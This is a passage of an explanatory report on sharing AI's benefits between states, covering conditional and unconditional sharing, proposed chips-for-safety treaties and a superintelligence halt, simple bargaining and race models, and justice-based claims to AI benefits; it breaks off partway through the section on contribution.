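# Conditional and unconditional sharing of AI's benefits between states

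## What is AI benefit sharing, and what makes it conditional?

AI benefit sharing is a deliberate effort to widen international access to the economic or social benefits of artificial intelligence beyond what markets alone would provide. The benefit may be money, the use of an AI system, or the hardware and skills needed to build one. Governments and companies in the few countries that lead in AI share these benefits with other states, their firms and their citizens. Sharing is conditional when a recipient gets or keeps the benefit only if it does, or refrains from, something specified, such as joining a treaty or capping the size of its own AI projects. It is unconditional when it does not depend on the recipient's conduct or membership.

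The core of this definition comes from *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The least obvious part of the definition is its comparison with markets. AI already crosses borders through ordinary trade, and the price of using a model of given ability keeps falling. A firm that sells subscriptions in Kenya because Kenyans will pay for them is trading. If it lowers the price there, it may be sharing, or it may be charging the price that earns it the most, as streaming and software firms already do when they vary prices by region. The line between sharing and trade is blurry, and state programmes that finance exports could fall on either side.

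### Who has the technology

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. To train one, developers use computers to process vast amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. Using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write software, is called inference. Training and inference both run on AI chips, which are processors (most commonly GPUs) specialised for the arithmetic involved. The capacity these chips supply is called compute.

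Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips wired together, while a finished model can run on a modest number. A giver can therefore provide enough compute to use AI but not enough to build a competing model. This separation is imperfect, because running a model with more compute also improves its performance on mathematics and reasoning.

Few countries can supply any of this. Dennis and colleagues put the cost of the compute for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at an estimated $78 million, and cite a projection of up to $1 billion for a single training run by 2027. The chips are even harder to obtain. The Dutch company ASML controls the supply of the lithography machines that print the most advanced ones, and the American firm NVIDIA dominates their design. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists five places that together control the critical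 steps, all aligned on security: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Building that supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars, so a newcomer cannot copy it quickly. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, as summarised in Financial Express' *AI leadership remains concentrated in THESE countries, says World Bank*, describes a feedback effect in which strong AI economies attract researchers and investment, which produce better models, which attract more of both. The Bank warns that developing countries may come to depend on technologies they do not control.

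The kind of model states use partly determines how dependent they become. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers use the model over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run or adapt them, given enough compute. Hindustan Times' *Two sides to China’s open AI proposal* likens closed models to renting and open ones to owning, with higher infrastructure costs for the owner. In November 2026, a UN scientific panel advised that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel said countries can build useful language models on modest budgets with open weights, rented compute and curated local data. This gives many states an outside option, or a fallback if they refuse a deal, though it is a weaker one for states that want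 frontier models.

### What there is to share

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into three forms, which follow the stages of the AI business from inputs to profits.

**Development resources** are the compute, data, technical talent and knowledge of training methods used to build AI. India, for example, has committed to offer 38,000 GPUs at subsidised rates, but that alone is a national programme. Gill and Dhar point out in *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure* that compute in Hyderabad does little for a researcher in Accra without agreed rules on access, scheduling and data. Their model for such rules is the computing grid behind CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The grid links 170 centres in 42 countries and serves more than 12,000 scientists.

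**Access to systems** means using models that somebody else has built. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, a government lender, authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI technology. That sum is tiny compared with what access costs users in poor countries. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in the poorest group of countries.

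**Financial proceeds** are money earned from AI. Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, an AI company would promise in advance to give away a meaningful part of any profits above some very high threshold. Governments could get a similar result by taxing AI profits and raising foreign aid, but their record on aid gives little reason for confidence. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

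The most valuable form of sharing depends on the recipient. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Free use of an excellent model does not directly help a village without a connection, but cash can pay for the connection or for something unrelated to AI. A government that wants its own AI industry would probably prefer chips and trained engineers.

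### Two rationales, and where they part

On the justice rationale, states should share AI's benefits because people or states are entitled to them or need them. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) defends a strong version of this rationale, arguing that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to inventing it. On this view, an opportunity to benefit is not enough to satisfy the claim.

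The safety rationale for sharing is that it lowers the risk of catastrophe from AI, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help. Sharing could reward states for adopting common safety standards. It could reduce what a state loses by coming second in an AI race, so that a state running behind has less reason to take risks to catch up. It could also spread protective tools, such as systems that detect disease outbreaks early.

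Dennis and colleagues sort the motives somewhat differently, into economic growth, technological self-determination (a country's capacity to develop and regulate technology on its own terms) and geopolitics. Growth and self-determination belong with justice. Geopolitics includes both safety agreements and national advantages, such as a bigger market share for American firms and diplomatic support against China. These advantages may explain a good deal of actual sharing, but they don't by themselves make it just or safe.

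Suppose a leading state has a fixed budget of benefits and two candidates to receive it. One is a poor country with no frontier AI programme. Many of its people live on less than $3 a day, as one person in ten does worldwide, and its government cannot afford to compete in AI. High public debt leaves much of the developing world little room for costly AI industrial policy, as Grigorian (2026) observes in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*. The country's claim to the benefits on grounds of justice is about as strong as any could be. Yet it can offer almost no safety in return, because a promise not to train a frontier model adds little when the state could not train one anyway.

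The other candidate is a rival a few months behind the leader. Its citizens are much better off than the poor country's, so their need is less urgent. But if the rival held back, one of the very few projects able to produce a dangerous system would be gone, so a giver that cares only about preventing catastrophe should offer it a lot. The giver would spend its budget on the poor country if it allocated by need, but mostly on the rival if it allocated by risk averted per dollar.

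A country without an AI programme of its own can still host other people's data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats an unregulated "compute haven" as a serious danger, so even a small state's cooperation can matter. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import large numbers of advanced chips, fall somewhere between the two candidates. If leading states reward restraint, another state might also speed up a risky programme in order to be rewarded for slowing it down.

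### What conditions demand, and when they take effect

Five kinds of demand recur. The most general is treaty membership. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an early version, in which an international body would hold safe, advanced technology and countries would get access by joining a regime that commits them to stricter regulation or to limits on military AI. A giver can also ask directly for safety regulation, meaning domestic laws on how companies test and secure their models. A third demand is a compute limit, which caps the computing power the recipient may use to train or run AI systems.

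Monitored-use conditions apply to how the recipient uses the benefit and don't require it to change its laws. Cloud companies, for instance, could classify the jobs that customers run, to check that nobody is training a high-risk model on donated capacity. Under political alignment conditions, the recipient must be, or become, friendly to the giver. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the G7 governments discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, while China's foreign minister invited every country to join a new AI cooperation organisation. Commercial terms can also tie the recipient to the giver, even if nobody mentions foreign policy. For example, the recipient might have to buy all its cloud services from the giver's companies or agree not to develop competing models.

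When a condition applies matters about as much as what it requires. A state meets an entry condition once, for example by signing an agreement or passing a law, and then receives the benefit. This is easy to check, but a government can stop enforcing the law after the chips arrive. A condition on continued access lasts as long as the benefit does, so someone has to keep monitoring compliance. Terms of withdrawal determine who decides that a breach has occurred, how much warning the recipient gets, and whether it loses all or only part of the benefit. Withdrawal can be severe even when the entry conditions are mild, especially once hospitals and tax offices run on the shared system.

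### Hazard-related and bargaining conditions

The demands above can serve two different purposes, and much of the argument about conditional sharing depends on distinguishing them. A hazard-related condition limits the danger of what is shared. Under a bargaining condition, the provider withholds a benefit to obtain conduct unrelated to that benefit's own dangers. Both labels are this report's own.

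A pharmacist who asks for a prescription before handing over a strong drug is imposing a hazard-related condition. A pharmacist who asks for the customer's vote is bargaining. Almost every demand on the list can take either shape:

| Demand | Hazard-related version | Bargaining version |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty membership | A state receives a powerful model after joining a treaty whose inspectors check how members guard such models | A state receives money for clinics after joining the same treaty |
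| Safety regulation | The recipient's law must secure the data centres that will hold donated chips | The recipient gets cheap access to a tutoring system if it regulates its own AI developers |
| Compute limit | Nobody may use the donated chips for training runs above a set size | The recipient gets a share of AI profits if it limits the chips it already owns |
| Monitored use | The provider screens requests to the shared model for signs of weapons work | The provider pays for a power grid in return for inspecting unrelated computing projects |
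| Political alignment | The recipient must not pass the chips on to a state likely to misuse them | The recipient must vote with the giver at the United Nations |

Whether a safety condition addresses a hazard or serves as a bargaining condition depends largely on the form of the benefit. Money carries little danger, so nearly every safety condition on it is a bargaining condition. Powerful models and large quantities of chips are dangerous in themselves, which leaves more room for conditions that address those dangers. Some conditions are hard to classify. A "trusted partner" test, for example, might screen out governments that would let a model leak, or it might reward diplomatic loyalty.

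Whether a condition is hazard-related or bargaining determines the kind of defence it needs. The giver can defend a hazard-related condition by pointing to the dangers of what it is sharing. For a bargaining condition, it needs a further argument for why this benefit should depend on the conduct it is asking for. Neither label settles whether a condition is justified, since a bargaining condition may have an excellent aim, such as stopping a reckless training run, and a hazard-related one may be far stricter than the hazard warrants. Whether a bargain of this kind can amount to coercion is a separate question.

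### Revocable access and shared power

A benefit is revocable if the giver can take it back. Access to a closed model over the internet is the clearest case, since the provider can switch it off within hours. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern and obliged the company to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Foreign customers lost the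 service even if they had followed every rule. A government can lift such an order as quickly as it issues one, but the risk of a sudden suspension still makes it hard to plan a public service around the model.

By contrast, nobody can recall downloaded weights. Chips lie in between. The giver ordinarily can't control a chip in a foreign data centre, but engineers could change that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a design in which each chip would need a regularly renewed electronic certificate and would slow down or stop without it, so its use would remain conditional even after a sale.

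Revocability lets a giver enforce conditions after the benefit has arrived and correct mistakes, such as sharing a model that turns out to be more dangerous than its tests suggested. But the recipient must trust the giver's future governments as well as its present one. *Structured access* (2022) argues for letting people use a model without owning it, while the developer keeps control. It concedes the criticism that this centralises power in the developer's hands, and in response proposes placing the developer under a wider system of governance.

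Writers on AI strategy also distinguish benefit sharing in a narrow sense from power-sharing. Providing medicines, aid money or monitored use of a model leaves the relative power of giver and recipient roughly unchanged. The usual examples of power-sharing, which does change it, are handing over a frontier model's weights, supplying offensive military technology, and granting a veto over whether the giver may deploy its next system. The distinction is not sharp, because a large enough stream of money that nobody can cut off also becomes a form of power. It also differs from the distinction between revocable and irrevocable sharing. A shipment of vaccines can't be taken back but doesn't shift the balance of power, while a seat with a veto gives the recipient real power that the giver might later try to take away.

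Both distinctions matter most for a rival near the frontier. A state that gives up its own programme may need years to rebuild it, so access that the leader can end within hours is poor compensation. The rival therefore has good reason to insist on weights or a veto, but the leader has good reason to refuse, because it cannot get the weights back if the rival restarts its programme.

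## What conditional deals have been proposed, and how are they meant to make AI safer?

Most proposals for conditional sharing offer something the giver can stop supplying, usually AI chips or time on supervised computers, which avoids the standoff over weights and vetoes. In return, a state lets outsiders check how AI is developed on its territory, or accepts a cap on that development. This should make AI safer because fewer projects would run without oversight, and a government that regulates its own developers would have less reason to fear losing them to a laxer neighbour. The proposals differ on how much restraint to require and how hard to press a state that refuses.

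### Chips in exchange for safety rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a scheme modelled on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on promoting the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while containing its dangers. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out (above all poorer members), and stopping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, largely through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

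Each commitment supports the others. A government that makes its developers test their models for dangerous abilities may lose some business to countries that don't. Shared benefits compensate it for part of that loss, and export controls deny those countries the chips that would attract developers.

The scheme would regulate only models whose abilities add meaningfully to large-scale risks, and each state could treat other models as it liked. Poorer members could choose among several benefits, including subsidised use of frontier models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to lead the drafting of the sharing commitments, partly because many of them think that similar nuclear programmes fell short, and partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

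A state that did not join would lose access to the chips and data centres needed for frontier AI, and a member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the same loss. Inspectors from a central body would look for breaches, members would review one another, and the most powerful members would use their own intelligence services and diplomats. Exclusion is a serious threat because, by O'Keefe's figure, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain.

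He also warns that a recipient might collect chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. The benefits therefore have to be useful enough to attract members but hard to keep after leaving.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes two institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that didn't meet the agency's standards. A refused state could change its rules to meet the standards and apply again.

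This is a fairly pure example of a hazard-related condition, because a state would need these chips to train a dangerous model. It also affects little of the ordinary electronics trade. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in an earlier paper that the best AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips. The chips are also hard to stockpile, because new generations overtake them within years or even months. A state that wants to stay at the frontier therefore has to keep buying new ones, which gives it a reason to continue complying.

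Belfield concedes that such an agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that need less compute. It would also divide the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not, a long-standing complaint about nuclear non-proliferation. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, as large importers without strong frontier regulation, might resent it. He expects the first version of the agency to leave China out. He answers the charge of hostility by arguing that his agreement would let China earn access to the best chips by showing that it complied, which the 2024 export controls did not allow.

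Both schemes suit a world in which private companies build frontier AI and governments regulate them. O'Keefe admits that a government will find it harder to police its own AI programme, and that it may be lenient with a favoured national company for security reasons.

### A halt, with penalties for staying out

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) ask for far more restraint. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which could take decades. Members could keep using existing AI.

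The agreement measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. GPT-4 took about twenty times the upper limit to train, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

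The coalition would also ban research into better training methods, which is probably the hardest part of the plan to accept. Without this ban, the compute limit would gradually stop working, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is too little to require even monitoring.

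The paper describes the rewards for joining only briefly, as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It predicts that most states will join because their leaders will come to fear superintelligence. A post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that members could use the coalition's computing clusters, under supervision, for socially beneficial purposes, and that richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs.

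The penalties are much more developed. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement and deny those countries chips and chip-making equipment. They could then impose economic sanctions and visa bans. If any state, inside or outside the agreement, made a credible move towards superintelligence, the coalition could escalate to cyber operations and then to seizing, disabling or, in extreme cases, destroying hardware. A member that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and would face the same measures if it later pursued superintelligence.

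A state that refuses O'Keefe's or Belfield's offer loses a supply of chips, but one that refuses MIRI's and builds anyway may lose its data centres. Scher and colleagues defend this severity by arguing that a single reckless project could undo everyone else's caution. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the pause would last until the next competitor caught up, probably a couple of years later. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

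### Other terms, and treaties without a bargain

Unlike these deals, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty makes continued AI development, rather than access to benefits, conditional on safety. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose that AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, audit every model above a compute threshold. If an institute finds the risk unacceptable, the state must ensure that development pauses. The treaty's listed provisions include no reward for joining or penalty for refusing, which is odd because the same paper reviews possible incentives and concludes that benefit sharing and trade are the most promising.

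The trade incentive comes from an earlier proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an international body would certify countries and certified countries would restrict AI trade with the rest. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* compares this arrangement to aviation, where states keep out flights from places that the UN's civil aviation body has not certified. Trade restrictions need no aid budget, so they appeal to the countries imposing them. But a ban on AI imports hurts only countries that have AI to export, and most countries have little to export.

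In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI, slow its adversaries' access to chips, and offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in return for their support for its strategy. Scher and colleagues class the essay among plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents". Because the recipients would give political support rather than safety guarantees, any gain in safety would depend mostly on what the democracies do with their lead.

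*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offers the clearest contrast to all these bargains. Article VII commits members to work in good faith towards measures that would distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. It sets no condition on who receives them, so a country that rejects the treaty has as good a claim as one that signs. The treaty sets exact limits on AI, with a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation above 10²¹, but Article VII creates only a duty to collaborate. It names no fund, amount or deadline, so the commitment to share is too vague for anyone to rely on.

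| Proposal | What members get | What members must do | What happens to those who refuse or cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Access to chips and frontier models; for poorer members also technical help or cash | Regulate frontier AI and help to enforce export controls | No access to frontier hardware; expulsion for members that cheat |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Large imports of the best AI chips; help with skills and infrastructure | Meet the agency's standards and accept monitoring | No large chip imports until they comply |
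| Halt to superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | Supervised compute, safe applications, help with costs | Stop large training runs and some research; admit inspectors | Import bans, chip denial and sanctions; ultimately disruption of dangerous projects |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Nothing specified | Audit large models and pause those with unacceptable risks | Nothing specified |
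| Global compute cap (Miotti) | Nothing reserved for members; a general promise of global distribution | Ban the largest models and regulate smaller ones | No set penalty; enforcement left largely to a future agency |

### When a state joins, and when it keeps complying

A simple model shows what these offers must achieve. Let b be the value of the benefit to the recipient and c the cost of complying. Let p be the chance that the giver keeps its promise, m the chance that inspectors detect cheating, and u the value of the outside option that the state gives up by joining. The promise is worth p × b on average, so a state joins if

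p × b − c ≥ u.

After joining, it could cheat. A cheat avoids the cost c but loses the benefit if inspectors catch it, so it can expect (1 − m) × p × b. An honest member can expect p × b − c. Comparing the two, a state keeps complying if

m × p × b ≥ c.

Suppose, for illustration, that b = 10, c = 4, p = 0.7 and u = 2. The promise is worth 7, which leaves 3 after the cost of complying. That is more than the outside option of 2, so the state joins. It keeps complying if m, the chance that inspectors catch cheating, is at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

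If a rival power makes a better offer and u rises to 5, the state will refuse the deal, because joining is still worth only 3. The giver could win the state back by raising the benefit from 10 to about 12.9, or by keeping the benefit the same and raising p, the chance that it keeps its promise, from 0.7 to 0.9. Reliability can therefore substitute for generosity, although a giver has to give up some freedom of action to become more reliable. The American order of June 2026, which cut off foreign customers who had broken no rule, presumably lowered p for later American offers. Making such promises credible is a problem of institutional design.

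The compliance rule assumes that a state caught cheating gets nothing. If the state can still take the rival's offer, it loses only the difference between the two deals, and the rule becomes m × (p × b − u) ≥ c. A rival supplier can therefore make a deal harder to enforce even after the state has signed it. With the original numbers, inspectors would have to catch cheating 80% of the time instead of 57%.

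The form of the benefit also matters. Suppose the giver can take back only half of what it has shared, because the other half consists of model weights. A state that cheats then risks losing a benefit worth 3.5 but saves 4, so it would gain by cheating even if inspection were perfect. This example illustrates O'Keefe's worry and explains the appeal of Belfield's chips, which arrive in batches and go out of date.

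Penalties change the first comparison by making refusal worse. If the rival's offer is worth 5 and the coalition's sanctions would reduce that by 2, refusing is worth 3. The state is then just willing to join, but it ends up with 3 instead of the 5 it would have had if the coalition had left it alone. A larger gift could also have secured its agreement without making it worse off, and that difference will matter to whether the offer is coercive.

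If the benefit is unconditional, the state receives p × b whether or not it joins, so it compares p × b − c with p × b + u. The benefit cancels, leaving −c ≥ u, which is false if the state gives up anything by complying (c) and its outside option has any value (u). The benefit also cancels from the decision to comply, since a state that cheats keeps it even when caught. In this model, an unconditional benefit, however large, therefore gives a state no reason to join or comply. It might still reduce danger in other ways, but the model covers only the bargain.

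The model also leaves out a state's own interest in safety. A government that wants strict AI rules anyway has a low c and may join even if offered almost nothing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* points out that many countries outside the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, follow its rules because they consider them useful. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on a similar motive, fear of superintelligence. It probably works best for the United States and China, because either could wreck a halt by leaving it. A small country would enjoy most of the protection whether or not it joined, so this fear gives it less reason to take part.

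### Rewards and penalties in a race

In a race, a state's best choice also depends on what its competitors do. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled this in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better. Pairs of developers race for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one skips them and moves faster. If an unsafe developer wins, a disaster wipes out its gains with some probability.

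The results depend on that probability. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. When the risk of disaster is above about 78%, safe behaviour spreads without incentives. When it is below about 33%, the group as a whole does better by taking the risk. Between these values, everyone would be better off if all played safe, but imitation pushes them towards unsafe behaviour, so incentives are useful in this range.

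Han and colleagues then added two kinds of safe player that give up some of their own speed to influence others. One penalises unsafe opponents by slowing them down, and the other rewards safe partners by speeding them up. Through most of the middle range, penalties reduced unsafe behaviour at least as much as rewards did, and they could help even when they slowed the punisher as much as the offender. Rewards did better only when they slowed the giver a lot but sped up the partner by considerably more.

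The formula for rewards shows why their efficiency matters. If a reward slows the giver by 1.5 units and speeds up its partner by 3, the risk level above which rewarders have the advantage over unsafe players falls from 78% to about 44%. If the giver loses as much speed as the partner gains, the level doesn't fall. Rewarders also stayed rare, because safe players who accepted rewards without giving any did better. Leading states could likewise be tempted to let one another pay for benefit sharing.

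When risk was low, effective penalties suppressed fast development that would have benefited the whole group, but rewards did not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards as the safer choice while the level of risk is unknown, and stronger penalties once it is clearly high. This gives some support to starting with an offer like O'Keefe's and keeping measures like MIRI's in reserve.

That support is limited. The rewards in the model make a competitor faster, so the closest real equivalent is giving chips to a careful rival. The model has no equivalent of giving cash or medical tools to a country outside the race. The model also makes the careless winner bear the disaster, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that never took part. Counting that harm would make unsafe development bad for the group at lower levels of risk and weaken the objection to penalties.

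### Which states these offers can move

Large chip importers such as the Gulf states are the best targets. They want a product they can't make, and each new generation of chips gives the supplier another chance to ask for compliance. Their decision depends mostly on u, which depends on whether China is inside the coalition. Under O'Keefe's and Belfield's schemes, China would probably start outside and could make a competing offer. Under MIRI's, it would be a founding member. The MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. A coalition that included both would therefore leave importers almost no alternative, which would make the deal more effective but also give them little power to negotiate.

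Poor countries without frontier projects give up little by accepting a ban on large training runs, but they may hesitate over the cost of monitoring, which is large relative to their economies. MIRI therefore proposes to share that cost. If these countries joined, it would close them off as potential havens for compute and laboratory staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the banned research, so even a few who relocated could matter.

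If a country can use open-weight models instead, subsidised access to a frontier model is worth only as much as that model's advantage over them. A large advantage could justify joining a deal to meet a hospital system's demanding research needs, but perhaps not to translate a ministry's forms.

China and the United States could gain mainly each other's restraint from a deal. In the model, b is then the rival's halt and p is the chance that the rival is really halting, so the deal depends on verification. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have physical access to chips and each power to be free to check the other independently. But a state may refuse a deal because it expects its rival to cheat in secret, or because inspections could expose its own secrets, as *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns.

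Rewards will do little to sway a government that believes it can reach superintelligence first and control it. Such a government expects to gain a decisive lead over every other country if it refuses the deal, and it would see access to supervised computers as a poor substitute. Under the MIRI team's proposal, the coalition would respond to such an attempt with sabotage or force. The team acknowledges that this threat must also convince countries it doesn't target, because those with their own chips may abandon the agreement and start racing too if they doubt that the coalition can stop the project.

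## Are AI's benefits owed to other countries as a matter of justice?

If other countries already have a claim to AI's benefits, offering them chips in exchange for safety rules demands something in return for what they are owed. It is like an employer withholding last month's wages until staff agree to work the weekend. If the benefits belong to the countries and companies that lead in AI, the offer is a bargain, like a bonus for weekend work.

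Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They offer five arguments for this and admit that each has gaps. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to do some of the sharing.) They conclude that the claim holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it, and that free access, cheap access or a share of the profits could each satisfy it. They say little about conditions. Working out which conditions a giver may impose requires examining each ground for the claim separately, because a claim based on poverty covers different benefits and different people from one based on exposure to danger.

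### Need and equality

The argument from need starts with human rights to food, health, shelter and education. If people lack these, and a technology is the only way or the best feasible way to provide them, whoever controls the technology has a duty to help. The duty falls first on people's own state. If that state can't or won't fulfil it, the duty passes to those most able to act, who may include foreign governments and AI companies.

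The weakness of this argument is that few people's basic rights depend on AI yet, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede. They say only that this could change if AI becomes a transformational technology like the steam engine, and if people can claim technology that is important, but not strictly necessary, for meeting their basic rights. The claim also ends once people's basic needs are met. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh favour sharing technology over sending money partly because foreign aid comes with conditions and distortions, and they cite the good that mobile phones have done in poor countries. This comparison is too favourable to AI, because a farmer owns her phone, whereas a provider can withdraw a closed model overnight. It is therefore at least as easy to attach conditions to AI access as to aid.

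Claims based on need are therefore very strong, but they cover only a few benefits. If a clinic has no doctor and depends on a diagnostic model, a leading state may not withhold the model, even if the patients' government has rejected a compute limit. The state may respond to that rejection by withholding a cluster of training chips, since nobody's health or schooling depends on it.

Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge defend larger claims of justice across borders. John Rawls had argued that inequalities within a society must work to the advantage of its worst-off members. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Beitz applied that principle to the whole world, because he thought international trade and investment had become a system of cooperation much like a domestic economy. Pogge's *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) starts from a less demanding moral premise, that people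 must not harm one another. It adds a more contested factual premise, that rich countries uphold economic rules which foreseeably keep others poor. One of these rules lets whoever holds power in a country sell its natural resources, even a dictator who keeps the money. If Pogge is right, sharing AI's benefits with the people harmed by such rules is closer to compensation than to generosity.

A simpler argument does not depend on the economics. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a high-income country, and neither child chose where to be born. If it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, those who gain most from AI have a reason to narrow the gap.

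Gabriel and Kasirzadeh favor using AI to reduce inequality between countries because technology shapes a country's later opportunities, and because rich countries aren't sending enough money anyway. These reasons make AI a useful means to equality, but they don't give anyone a right to AI in particular. A leading state could refuse to send chips and still meet the claim of justice by sending something else worth as much to the recipient.

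Under the equality argument, a giver can thus attach many conditions meant to reduce hazards, provided it replaces what it withholds with something safer. It has little scope to bargain by imposing conditions that would shrink a poor country's total share. The Gulf states are richer than the world average, so neither need nor equality gives them much of a claim to subsidised chips. A leading AI state can therefore bargain with them without withholding anything it owes on these grounds, and they are also among the easiest states to influence with chips.

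### Payment for bearing a risk

Other grounds, such as exposure to risk, give wealthy people a claim too. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If building superintelligence carries some risk of human extinction, she bears part of that risk without having agreed to it. They argue that fairness therefore entitles her to a share of the benefits in proportion to that risk if things go well.

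They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider paying people for the risk itself. Compensation that waits until the harm occurs may be useless, because by then the victim may be dead or the culprit unable to pay.

They also warn against applying the principle too eagerly. Suppose a research project exposes outsiders to a risk with an expected harm of 10, but its discoveries bring them benefits worth 30. If the researchers have to compensate outsiders for the risk and can't charge them for the benefits, they may drop a project that would have left the outsiders better off.

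The amount owed is a harder problem. If AI carries a 1% chance of extinction and each life is valued at $1 million, much less than American regulators use, the risk costs each person $10,000, or $76 trillion for 7.6 billion people. That is close to the output of the entire world in 2017, which Bostrom and colleagues put at $81 trillion. No developer could pay such a sum in advance, so the money would have to come out of the gains from AI. They estimate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output could give everyone $40,000 a year.

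However, a payment that arrives only if the project succeeds is like winnings from a bet, and the girl never agreed to bet. The same reasoning gives her at least as good a claim to have the project stopped, so it supports the halt that Scher and colleagues propose as much as it supports benefit sharing.

It makes little sense to condition her compensation on her government's behaviour, because her claim comes from her exposure to the risk, which continues whether or not her government signs a treaty. A factory that owes its neighbours money for poisonous fumes can't restrict payment to those who join its trade association. The developer does owe less if it makes its project safer. It may also choose a safe form of payment, such as cash instead of model weights, because nobody can demand compensation in a form that would endanger everyone else.

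This ground applies even to the citizens of a rival power. If the United States and China both run dangerous projects, each country's public has a claim against the other country's developers. The two governments might agree to cancel these claims against each other, but they couldn't cancel the claims of Azerbaijanis, who face the risks from both projects though their country runs neither.

### Contribution through data, labour and knowledge

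AI developers build on the work of an enormous number of people. That work includes the centuries-old logic of Leibniz and Boole and, more recently, public research, online writing, and the labour of miners who dig up minerals for the hardware. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone who contributes should get something back, and that wages and taxes don't repay all of them fairly.

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people don't acquire an enforceable debt just because others have provided them with a benefit. If neighbours broadcast music that a passer-by enjoys, they can't charge her for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies differ from the passer-by because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it.

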